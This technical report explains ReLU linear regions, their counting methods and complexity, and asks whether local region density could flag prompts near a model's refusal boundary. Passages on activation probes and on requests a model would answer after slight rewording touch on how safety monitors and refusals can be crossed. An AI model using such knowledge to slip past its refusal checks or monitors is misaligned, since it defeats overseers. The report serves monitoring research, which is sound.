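# Counting Local Linear Regions to Find Where a Language Model's Behavior Flips

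## What is a linear region, and why count them near a prompt?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the image might have. It computes these outputs using small elements called units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Units that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training gradually changes the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

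The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. The graph of ReLU has a single bend, at zero. Networks need bends of some kind, because a stack of purely linear layers collapses into one linear layer, however deep it is. ("Linear" in this literature usually allows an added constant; mathematicians say "affine".)

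### How a network cuts up its input space

An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off for that input. As long as the pattern stays the same, the off units output zero and the on units pass their totals along unchanged, so the network only multiplies and adds. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) show in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* how to reduce this computation to a single formula. Setting the weights and bias of every off unit to zero and multiplying through the layers gives f(x) = Wx + b, which agrees with the network at every input that shares the pattern.

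The inputs that share a pattern form a cell with flat walls. A unit in the first layer switches where its total is zero, which happens along a straight line if the input consists of two numbers, and along a flat sheet in higher dimensions. Units in later layers add new walls, which bend where they cross a wall from an earlier layer, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains. Cells on either side of a wall differ in the state of one unit, so their formulas tend to be similar.

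A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function. At a region boundary, some unit switches between on and off, and the network's slope changes. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines the boundary by the slope alone, as the inputs where the gradient jumps. Regions defined this way are nearly the same as cells, which are sets of inputs that share one on/off pattern. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) notes that the literature often conflates the two. They differ, for example, when every unit in one layer is off, because the output is then constant whatever the earlier units do, and many cells merge into one region. For typical weights this is rare enough that the two counts are close.

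### Where the answer changes

A classifier returns one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two labels tie for the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, so it is zero on the boundary. With only two labels, the sign of the difference between their scores shows which label wins. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this standard definition of a decision boundary to language models.

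A network with one input and three hidden units is enough to show how region boundaries and decision boundaries come apart:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5

A positive value means "yes" and a negative value means "no". As x grows, the three units switch on at 0, 1 and 2, which are the region boundaries.

| Inputs | Units on | g(x) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | −0.5 | no |
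| 0 to 1 | ReLU(x) | x − 0.5 | no up to 0.5, then yes |
| 1 to 2 | ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) | 1.5 − x | yes up to 1.5, then no |
| above 2 | all three | −0.5 | no |

The graph is flat at −0.5, rises to a peak of 0.5 at x = 1, then falls back to −0.5 and stays flat. The answer flips at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Three units could form eight patterns, but only four occur, one for each region. The two outer regions share a formula but do not touch, so they count separately. Not everyone follows this convention. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. Under five of them g has four regions, but the sixth gives three because it does not require a region to be connected.

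A window that reaches 0.3 to either side of x = 0.5 covers 0.2 to 0.8. The answer flips inside it, but no unit switches. A window of the same size around x = 1 covers 0.7 to 1.3. A unit switches at its center, but g stays at 0.2 or above, so the answer is "yes" throughout. Someone counting region boundaries to find the flip would therefore count one at x = 1, where the margin is at its maximum, and none at x = 0.5, where the margin is zero. A larger window with a reach of 0.6 reverses the order, because the window around 0.5 then contains two region boundaries and the window around 1 still contains only one.

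The definitions don't require the hidden units' totals to reach zero near the inputs where the network's output g does. By a formula of Hanin and Rolnick, the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is the smallest value, over all hidden units, of the absolute value of the unit's total divided by the steepness of that total. The distance to a flip in the same region as the input is |g(x)| divided by the steepness of g. At x = 0.5 the three totals are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, all with slope 1, so the nearest region boundary is 0.5 away, while g is exactly zero. At x = 1 one unit's total is zero, so the input lies on a region boundary, while g is 0.5.

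A linear function on a line crosses zero at most once, so there must be a region boundary between any two flips of a yes-or-no answer. In g, the bend at 1 brings the answer back from "yes" to "no". A network whose answer flips many times within a small space must therefore bend many times there. But a network can also bend many times without its answer flipping, if its score never comes near zero.

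Trained networks show the same mismatch between region boundaries and decision boundaries. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained plain ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They searched the linear region around each of 1,000 test images for inputs that the network would label differently. In one network, a region contained 1.1 different labels on average. In another, which was just as accurate and differed only in the size of its training steps, the average was 8.8 out of a possible ten. The search covered each region out to its far edges, so the 8.8 figure does not mean that a small change to an image would change its label. It is, however, evidence against Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different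 labels. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, counted the flat pieces that make up a classifier's decision boundary and, separately, all of its linear pieces. They found that the two counts changed largely independently during training. If region boundaries do cluster around decision boundaries, training must have put them there, and establishing that requires evidence.

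### From classifiers to prompts

A large language model is usually a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. The models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers include GPT-2, which has 768 numbers per token and 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 8,192 numbers per token and 80 layers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. The layer's other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network like the ones above and processes each token separately. Normalization steps rescale the numbers along the way. After the last layer, the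 model converts the final token's numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Text comes in whole tokens, so "near a prompt" means near it in the space of these internal numbers. Researchers slightly shift the embeddings, or the running totals at some layer, and the shifted point usually doesn't match any actual text.

Picking the next token is classification with a very large set of labels. For whole replies, Liang and colleagues define a prompt as being on the decision boundary when two replies tie as the most probable. They estimate that one Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters has about 10^169,790 decision regions. Safety work needs a much coarser division, into replies that refuse a request and replies that comply with it. The refusal boundary is the set of prompts for which a model is equally likely to refuse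 or comply.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that trained networks bend most where their answer changes. If so, a high density of linear regions around a prompt could indicate that the prompt is near a point where the answer flips.

The idea comes mainly from Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), who reported in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* that late in training, the region boundaries of classifiers move away from the data points and gather along the decision boundary. Black and colleagues had earlier argued for a similar pattern. They reasoned that each ReLU folds the data, so a network that has to separate two classes should place its folds between them. Their tests on an image classifier only partly supported this. Region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes, but when the researchers scaled up the network's internal numbers, the answer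 often changed where region boundaries were sparse. More recently, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for a small language model, Pythia 160M, in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. During training, region boundaries thinned out around the inputs while the model's predictions became harder to change with small shifts of the embeddings. These were next-token predictions in ordinary text, which differ considerably from a decision to refuse.

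The count is useful for safety because it needs no labels. Models are often monitored with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to detect something such as a harmful request. Probes take little compute to run, but they need examples of what to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that a probe needs tens to hundreds of labelled examples, nearly always synthetic, and that the number depends mostly on how many kinds of conversation they must cover. A probe for one harm also can't simply be reused for another. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), extending the monitoring to biological weapons would require separate training data, policies and evaluations. Labelling may take less work than this suggests. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful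 of Positive Examples* (2026) reports good results from very few examples of the target, given plenty of ordinary data. However, one of its test tasks was spam detection, and the paper warns that success on that task doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehavior.

A count of region boundaries requires only the network and the input. Humayun and colleagues stress that their measure uses neither training data nor labels. In principle, the count could flag a harmful request that the model refuses now but would answer after a slight rewording, even if nobody had collected examples of that kind of request. But it could not distinguish that request from a harmless one that the model is close to refusing. At best, it would mark a prompt as unstable, and another check would have to determine whether the request is harmful.

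For even that much, three things have to be true.

A warning concerns one prompt at a time, so region density has to indicate nearby decision boundaries for individual prompts, not just on average over a dataset. The evidence for this is mixed. In drawings of small trained networks, *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) reports an apparent "repulsive force" that keeps the decision boundary away from the other region boundaries, roughly the opposite of what Humayun and colleagues saw.

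Linear regions are also harder to define in transformers. Many transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their units have no exact point at which they switch. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which breaks linearity even where no unit changes state. Zhang and Wu called the definition of linear regions for smooth activations an open problem. One can still count sign changes in such a model, but they no longer mark exact boundaries between linear regions.

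Refusal also has to behave like a decision boundary, with a reasonably sharp edge that small changes can cross. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, hypothesize such a "safety decision boundary". When they projected models' internal representations onto two dimensions, harmless prompts of a kind that models tend to refuse often lay close to the border between safe and harmful prompts. The projection shows where prompts lie relative to one another, but it doesn't measure how small a change would turn a refusal into an answer.

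## How many linear regions does a network have?

In a network with one hidden layer, the linear regions are the pieces into which flat cuts divide the input space. If the network has two inputs, each hidden unit draws one straight line across a plane. One line makes two pieces. A second line crosses the first and splits both pieces, making four. A third line crosses the other two at two points, which divide it into three stretches. Each stretch splits one piece in two, bringing the total to seven. Three units could have eight on/off patterns, but one of them never occurs.

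For n units and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. Three units and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Three units and one input give 1 + 3 = 4, the number of regions in the earlier example g. The formula goes back to a theorem about flat cuts that Zaslavsky proved in 1975. As Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, a network reaches this maximum when its cuts are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights almost always satisfy the condition, so for one layer the typical number is the maximum.

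When the n units far outnumber the d inputs, the sum is close to n^d/d!. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2^n and every pattern occurs. For example, a layer of 64 units with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input has 2^64 regions, about 18 quintillion.

### How depth multiplies regions

A second layer can do more than add cuts of its own, because the first layer can fold the input space. Two units are enough to compute

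t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It maps both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4, so every later layer gives the same output for both. If the next layer bends at 0.5, the bend appears twice in the original input, at 0.25 and at 0.75. Applying t twice gives four linear pieces between 0 and 1. Applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces and takes 20 units, while a single layer of 20 units can't have more than 21 regions on the whole line.

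The same trick works with more inputs. A layer that computes the absolute values of two inputs folds all four quadrants of the plane onto one. Any line that the next layer adds then appears in all four, like a cut through paper folded twice.

Montúfar and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the maximum. For d inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L units, each at least d wide, some choice of weights gives at least

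⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Every layer except the last shares its units out among the d coordinates and folds each coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times. The last layer then cuts the folded space as a single layer would, and the folds copy its cuts across the input space.

With two inputs and two layers of four units, the first layer makes 2² = 4 copies and the second cuts each copy into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 pieces, for 44 regions. One layer of eight units reaches 37. An earlier bound, from *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), lacks the exponent d on the folding factors. It guarantees only 22 regions here, too few to show any benefit from depth in so small a network. The gap widens quickly as layers are added:

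| Layers of four units | Total units | Regions some deep network reaches | Most regions with one layer of as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | at least 44 | 37 |
| 4 | 16 | at least 704 | 137 |
| 10 | 40 | at least 2,883,584 | 821 |

The number of linear regions can grow exponentially without finely tuned weights. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) proves that this growth still occurs when every weight and bias must be −1, 0 or 1, although the network then has to be somewhat wider or deeper.

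The advantage of depth depends on having few inputs. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) proved in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that when there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, one wide layer can have more regions than the same number of units split evenly across several layers. The wide layer can then produce all 2^n patterns. In a deep network, wherever the first layer is entirely off, the second layer receives a constant input and can produce only one pattern, so many combinations never occur. More generally, a layer with few active units passes on a low-dimensional image of its input, which later layers can't cut in many directions.

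### What networks typically do

A network reaches the maximum number of regions only with the best choice of weights, but training starts from random weights and doesn't optimize for the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick found that when the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions a straight line through the input space crosses is roughly proportional to the number of units times the length of the line. How the units are arranged in layers has little effect on this average.

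The argument handles one unit at a time. Let z(x) be the unit's weighted input at point x on the line, before the bias is added. The unit switches whenever z(x) crosses a threshold set by the bias, and each crossing adds at most one region boundary. If the threshold is random with probability density ρ, the average number of crossings is the integral of |z′(x)| ρ(z(x)) along the line. As long as the slope z′ and the density ρ stay bounded, this average is at most a constant times the line's length, and summing over the units gives the result.

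A unit whose total z zigzags can still cross its threshold many times, but only if the threshold lies within the range of the zigzags. Suppose z sweeps up and down 1,000 times within a band of width 0.001, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 1 that contains the band. With probability 0.001, the threshold falls in the band and the unit switches 1,000 times. Otherwise it never switches. The average is one switch, the same as for a total that rises steadily from one end of the interval to the other. To get many regions reliably, a network needs either very steep totals or thresholds placed within the range of the zigzags. The repeated fold t has both, because its slope doubles with every layer and each threshold is exactly halfway up.

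This also explains why the constructions are fragile. Hanin and Rolnick took Matus Telgarsky's network, which computes a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units, and added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small change to the weights never reduces the number of regions, so a network with very many regions is surrounded by others with at least as many. But "sufficiently small" can be tiny, and random weights may have almost no chance of landing that close.

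The theorem assumes that the weights and biases have continuous probability distributions, that the biases don't concentrate too tightly around particular values, and that the slopes stay bounded on average. Standard random initialization meets these conditions in networks that are wide relative to their depth. The last two conditions may not hold during training, so the number of regions then has to be measured. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of regions along a line started close to the number of units, dipped early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

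In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick ran a harder test. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which extra regions should help. The lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues implies that some network of this shape has at least 34.7 million regions. The average-case theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the maximum of 4,657 for a single layer of 96 units. The networks had close to the predicted number of regions before training, and training raised that number by only a small factor.

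"Few" is relative, however. For d inputs, the same paper bounds the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume by (T × number of units)^d/d!, where T is a constant. For a deep network with two inputs, this is far below the maximum. But the bound applies only when there are at least as many units as inputs. For a network with 192 hidden units and 784 input pixels, the theorem gives only 2^192, the number of conceivable patterns. The result about lines does help with high-dimensional inputs.

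### What counts as one region

The numbers so far mix regions and activation patterns, which does little harm for typical weights. For particular networks the choice of definition can matter a good deal, and Stargalla and colleagues give a small example. It is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units that computes

f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

The output is 0 in the upper left quadrant, −x in the part of the upper right quadrant above the diagonal, and −y everywhere else. The network therefore computes three formulas, each on one connected piece. Seven on/off patterns occur, though, because units switch inside the piece where the output is −y, and their effects on the output cancel. Two of the seven patterns occur only where y is exactly 0, which is a line with no area.

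| What counts as a region | Regions of f |
|---|---|
| Every on/off pattern that occurs | 7 |
| Every pattern that occurs on a set with some area | 5 |
| Convex pieces with one formula each, using as few as possible | 4 |
| Connected pieces with one formula, without their edges | 3 |
| Connected pieces with one formula, including their edges | 3 |
| All inputs that share a formula, connected or not | 3 |

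The convex count is four because the −y piece has an inward corner, so covering it takes two convex pieces. For any network, the counts never increase down the table. This report uses the fourth definition, in which a linear region is a connected set bounded by jumps in the slope.

The definitions in the top two rows depend on how a network computes its function, while the other four depend only on the function. Rewiring the network without changing its outputs can therefore change the number of activation patterns but not the number of linear regions. Confusing these definitions has caused errors. For example, Stargalla and colleagues found that one published counting algorithm works for a different definition from the one its paper states.

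### Why nobody can count them all

Even with the definition settled, counting the regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues studied how the computing time grows with the size of the network, using two standard grades of difficulty. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

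It is easy to tell whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. Bends can cancel only if the units' cuts coincide, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so an algorithm can group the units by cut and check whether the bends in each group cancel. Counting its regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. The sum of binomials does not remove this difficulty, because it gives the exact count only for cuts in general position. The hard cases are networks in which many cuts meet in special ways, for instance all at one point.

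With two or more hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one region, under the four definitions that depend only on the function. (Under the two that count patterns, the answer is yes as soon as any unit in the first layer has a nonzero weight.) The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula "not A, and either A or B", and let the inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes

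ReLU(1/3 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − D),

where D adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Each inner ReLU is a penalty for one part of the formula. ReLU(x₁) is 1 if A is true, which breaks "not A". ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 1 if A and B are both false, which breaks "either A or B". At (0, 1), where A is false and B is true, all the penalties vanish and the output is 1/3. At the other three corners a penalty of 1 pushes the total below zero, so the output is 0.

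The term D penalizes inputs between 0 and 1. It is needed because at x₁ = x₂ = ½, every "either … or" clause about A and B counts as satisfied, even if the clauses contradict one another. With D, the network's output has a small bump at each assignment that makes the formula true and is zero everywhere else. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output is zero everywhere and there is only one region. An algorithm that could always tell whether a network has one region or several could therefore also tell whether any given formula can be true, which is an NP-hard problem.

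Approximate counting is no easier in the worst case. With three or more hidden layers, a variant of the same idea makes each satisfying assignment add exactly 2^d regions, where d is the number of variables. A formula with no satisfying assignment then gives one region, and any other formula gives at least 2^d + 1. Even an estimate that could be too low by a factor of nearly 2^d would separate the two cases, so guaranteeing one is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers, again under the four definitions based on the function. Whether a good approximation is possible for one hidden layer remains open.

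These worst cases were built to be difficult, and trained networks might be easier. So far, though, exact counts have come from very small networks. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of MNIST classifiers with 22 hidden units by writing each network as an optimization problem with one yes-or-no variable per unit and listing the solutions. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) instead estimated the counts for the same networks by random sampling, which was much faster when there were many regions and usually gave the right order of magnitude.

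### Why a total doesn't help with one input

Among the 22-unit classifiers, those with more regions in total tended to be more accurate, provided that no layer was very narrow. But a network's total is the same for every input, so it can't be used to warn about a particular prompt. The theoretical bounds are even less specific because, as Serra and Ramalingam note, they are identical for all networks with the same layer sizes, regardless of training.

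The total number of regions also doesn't determine how many are near a given input. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying all of a network's biases by the same positive number stretches the pattern of regions without changing how many there are. Multiplying the biases in g by ten moves its region boundaries from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 10 and 20. There are still four regions, but the window within 0.6 of x = 0.5 now contains one boundary instead of two.

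The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary doesn't show this variation either. In the MNIST experiments, that average stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units. But within a single network with four layers of 16 units, Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance varied over many orders of magnitude from one input to another. A total also gives every boundary equal weight, however slightly the function bends there. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that many regions of trained networks are locally redundant because they have nearly the same formula.

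Researchers therefore have to measure the boundaries in a small neighborhood around an input to learn anything about that input. This also avoids most of the computational difficulty, because checking which units switch between a few nearby points takes only a few runs of the network.

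## How are the regions around one input counted?

All the local measures build on the distance from an input to the place where a unit switches, which is the size of the unit's total divided by the total's steepness. For a unit with weights w and bias b, this is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Here are three units that read two inputs, evaluated at the input (0.5, 0.2):

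| Unit | Formula for the total | Total at (0.5, 0.2) | ‖w‖ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ − 0.55 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | x₂ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | x₁ − x₂ − 0.35 | −0.05 | 1.414 | 0.035 |

A and C have the same total, but C's boundary is closer because C's total changes faster.

In the first layer, these distances determine which boundaries a circle around the input touches. A circle of radius 0.04 touches one, and a circle of radius 0.1 touches two. In later layers, the same formula gives a distance in the space of the layer's inputs, which is how Fahradyan and colleagues use it. To get a distance in the network's input space, ‖w‖ must be replaced with the length of the gradient of the unit's total with respect to the network's input, computed for every unit. A later unit's boundary bends wherever an earlier unit switches, so this method assumes that no other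 unit switches on the way, and only the smallest of the distances is certain to be right.

### The sign-change count

Humayun and colleagues avoid the gradients by testing a handful of nearby points:

1. Choose a radius r and P random directions in input space, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another.
2. Step from the input x by r along each direction and by r the opposite way. This gives a frame of 2P points around x.
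3. Run the frame through the network and record every hidden unit's total at every point.
4. Count the units whose total is positive at some frame points and negative at others, layer by layer, and add up the layers.

The method needs only forward runs of the network, 50 of them for P = 25. Humayun and colleagues call the result "local complexity". Another paper uses that name for a different quantity, so "sign-change count" is the safer term.

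For the same three units, with r = 0.1 and the two axes as directions, the frame points are (0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1). A's total is 0.05 at the first point and negative at the other three, so A counts. C's total is 0.05 at the first and last points and −0.15 at the other two, so C also counts. B's total stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so B does not count. The sign-change count is 2, which is also the correct count for the circle.

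The count is the number of boundaries, which can differ from the number of regions. Two boundaries make three regions if they don't cross within the neighborhood and four if they do. Here they cross at (0.55, 0.2), inside the frame, so there are four regions.

With r = 0.04, the count drops to 0. The totals of A and C range from −0.09 to −0.01, so neither changes sign, although C's boundary is only 0.035 away. That boundary runs diagonally, so a step of 0.04 along an axis brings the input only 0.028 closer to it. Turning the frame by 45 degrees puts one of its points past C's boundary and gives a count of 1.

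### What the frame misses

In two dimensions a badly turned frame loses at most a factor of 1.41 in reach. In high dimensions it loses far more. Let n be the direction that leads straight to a unit's boundary. A step of r along a frame direction v covers only r|n·v| of the way, so a first-layer unit counts only if its distance is less than r times the largest |n·v| in the frame. For a random direction in d dimensions, n·v behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of 2P such values is of order √(2 ln(2P)) standard deviations, so the frame reaches a distance of about

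r × √(2 ln(2P) / d).

For P = 25 and d = 4,096, the fraction is √(7.82 / 4,096), or 0.044. A frame of radius r crosses a typical boundary only if the boundary is at a distance of at most about 4% of r from the frame's center. The formula slightly overestimates this distance, and the median is nearer 3.4%. Using all 4,096 perpendicular directions takes 160 times as many runs and increases the distance only to 6.6%.

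The count can still be useful because inputs to the same network lose about the same fraction, so with P and r fixed, it roughly reflects how many boundaries lie within a much smaller ball. But values of r aren't comparable across models of different widths. The count for a single input also depends on which directions were drawn at random. Averaging over a thousand inputs, as Humayun and colleagues do, reduces this variation, but a warning about one prompt would need several frames around that prompt. The small change that flips an answer also usually follows a particular direction, which a random frame barely explores.

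The sign-change count can be lower than the number of units that switch within the ball, but never higher. If the total of a unit in any layer is positive at one frame point and negative at another, it must pass through zero somewhere on the straight line between them. That line lies within r of the input, so the unit switches inside the ball.

Depth can make the count miss more units. Suppose a unit in the next layer switches on when the function t from the previous section, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back, goes above 0.5. Around x = 0.5 with r = 0.3, the frame points are 0.2 and 0.8, and t is 0.4 at both. The unit is off at both points, so it isn't counted, even though it switches on at x = 0.25 and off again at x = 0.75.

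Humayun and colleagues measured how much a network deforms a frame by tracking the distances between the frame's points. Their convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, classified CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. In this network, the deformation grew almost exponentially with depth for larger radii but stayed low for r up to 0.014. They therefore used P = 25 and r = 0.005 in most experiments, and r = 0.0001 for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on a set of larger photographs.

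A small radius limits the deformation but also reduces how far the frame reaches. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a frame with r = 0.005 and P = 25 reaches only about 0.00025 toward a typical boundary.

Published checks of the method support its accuracy on average more than its accuracy for single inputs. In one check, Humayun and colleagues built a network of 50 layers with all biases at zero, so that every unit's boundary passes through the origin. They detected every boundary with a frame around the origin, even with P = 2. But this is the easiest case, because a boundary that passes through the center separates each frame point from its opposite.

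They also found that, in a random network, the count levels off as P grows, and concluded that a few directions can be enough. The formula for the reach predicts the same leveling off even when the frame misses most boundaries. Going from 25 directions to 100 extends the reach by only 16%.

The most relevant check compared the count with exact numbers of regions in a small MNIST network at 20 stages of training. Both followed a similar path, falling, rising and falling again. But these were trends over 500 training images, which can agree even if the count ranks individual images poorly.

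### Bounding the number from above

Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, present an algorithm that finds which units could switch within distance r of an input.

It goes through the layers in order. For each unit it stores the largest amount by which the unit's output could change anywhere in the ball. It also notes whether the output is certain to follow a single linear formula there. A unit in the next layer can then change its total by at most

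r × ‖L‖ + Σ |Mᵢ| Uᵢ.

L is the combined slope from all the earlier units whose formula is certain. The sum is over the earlier units whose formula is uncertain, where Mᵢ is the weight on unit i and Uᵢ is the most that unit's output can change. If the result is smaller than the absolute value of the unit's total at the input, the unit can't switch anywhere in the ball. If K units might still switch, the ball contains at most 2^K regions.

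For the three units and r = 0.04, the limits are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.057, and the totals have sizes 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05. Only C's limit exceeds the size of its total, so only C might switch. That gives at most two regions, and the true count is two. The algorithm finds the boundary that the axis-aligned frame missed.

In later layers the bound becomes too high, because the sum assumes that all the uncertain units change in the worst possible way at once. If two units always rise and fall together by the same amount, and a third subtracts one from the other, the third unit's total never changes, but the algorithm adds the two limits instead of canceling them. The overestimate grows from layer to layer, so the bound is informative only for small balls and shallow networks. Zhu and colleagues tested it with r = 0.4 on networks with two or three hidden layers that distinguished zeros from fours in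 MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. They give the running time as m² steps for a layer of m units, but one of those steps adds a whole row of coefficients, so the arithmetic grows more like m³.

When both use the same radius, the number of units that switch within the ball lies between the sign-change count and K. Zhu and colleagues' bound also guarantees that the whole ball lies in one linear region if K is zero.

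### Exact counts on lines and slices

An exact count is feasible if one gives up on the full neighborhood and looks only along a line or across a flat slice.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) follow a straight line from one input to another. At the starting point, they compute each unit's total and the rate at which it changes along the line. Dividing the total by the rate gives the distance at which the unit would switch if no other unit switched first. They move just past the nearest switch, update the rates, and repeat until they reach the other input.

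On the line from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.9, −0.2), C switches 6.25% of the way along, A at 12.5% and B at 50%, so the line passes through four regions. Earlier numerical methods instead compared activation patterns at evenly spaced points. Four such points, at the two ends and at one third and two thirds, show only three patterns and miss the short region between C's boundary and A's. Closer spacing would find it but requires more runs.

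The algorithm always moves by at least a minimum distance, 10⁻⁶ in the experiments, so that rounding errors can't keep it stuck at a boundary. It can therefore skip regions shorter than this. About 2% of the regions it found were at or below the minimum length.

A line in a random direction is a poor choice in high dimensions because it runs nearly parallel to most boundaries. Gamba and colleagues instead used closed paths that join a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself, which keeps the paths close to realistic images. The count covers only the regions along each path, not all those around the input.

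For two-dimensional slices there is SplineCam, a tool by Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*. The user picks a flat polygon in input space, for example one that passes through three training images. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. Each first-layer unit whose boundary meets the polygon cuts it along a straight line. The program computes all the points where these lines cross one another or the polygon's edges.
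2. It joins neighboring crossing points into a network of edges and searches for the smallest closed loops. Each loop outlines one region.
3. Within a region, the layers so far compute a single linear formula. Inserting this formula into a second-layer unit's total turns that unit's boundary into a straight line as well, valid inside this region only.
4. The program cuts every region along these new lines and continues with the next layer.

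SplineCam finds the decision boundary in the same way, by treating the output score as one more unit. It can therefore show the region boundaries and the decision boundary in one exact picture, which counting regions does not do.

SplineCam requires piecewise linear activation functions. The reported runs used double precision because the method solves many small systems of equations. It took 134 seconds to find about 132,000 regions in a network with one layer of 1,000 units, and around seven minutes to find 1,000 regions in VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

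The larger limitation is that a slice shows only two of thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical boundary appears about 45 times farther away in a random slice than it really is. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves the problem of efficiently extending the method to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

The result may depend on which slice is used. In the SplineCam paper, Humayun and colleagues placed 20 random slices around each of five training images and computed the average region area in each slice. This average varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than the areas of individual regions did within a slice. They suggest that one slice could be enough, but an average over many regions always varies less than the regions themselves, so this comparison is weak evidence. To rank inputs by region density, the differences between slices around one input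 must be small compared with the differences between inputs, and Humayun and colleagues didn't compare those.

### Averaging over shifted boundaries

The count jumps by one when a boundary moves from just outside the frame's reach to just inside it. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, smooth out this jump by adding random noise to every bias and averaging over the noise. In the first layer, changing a bias shifts a unit's boundary without rotating it.

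Their measure, which they too call "local complexity", is the expected boundary density. Let the noise be normal with standard deviation σ, and draw a small ball of radius ε around the input x. Then

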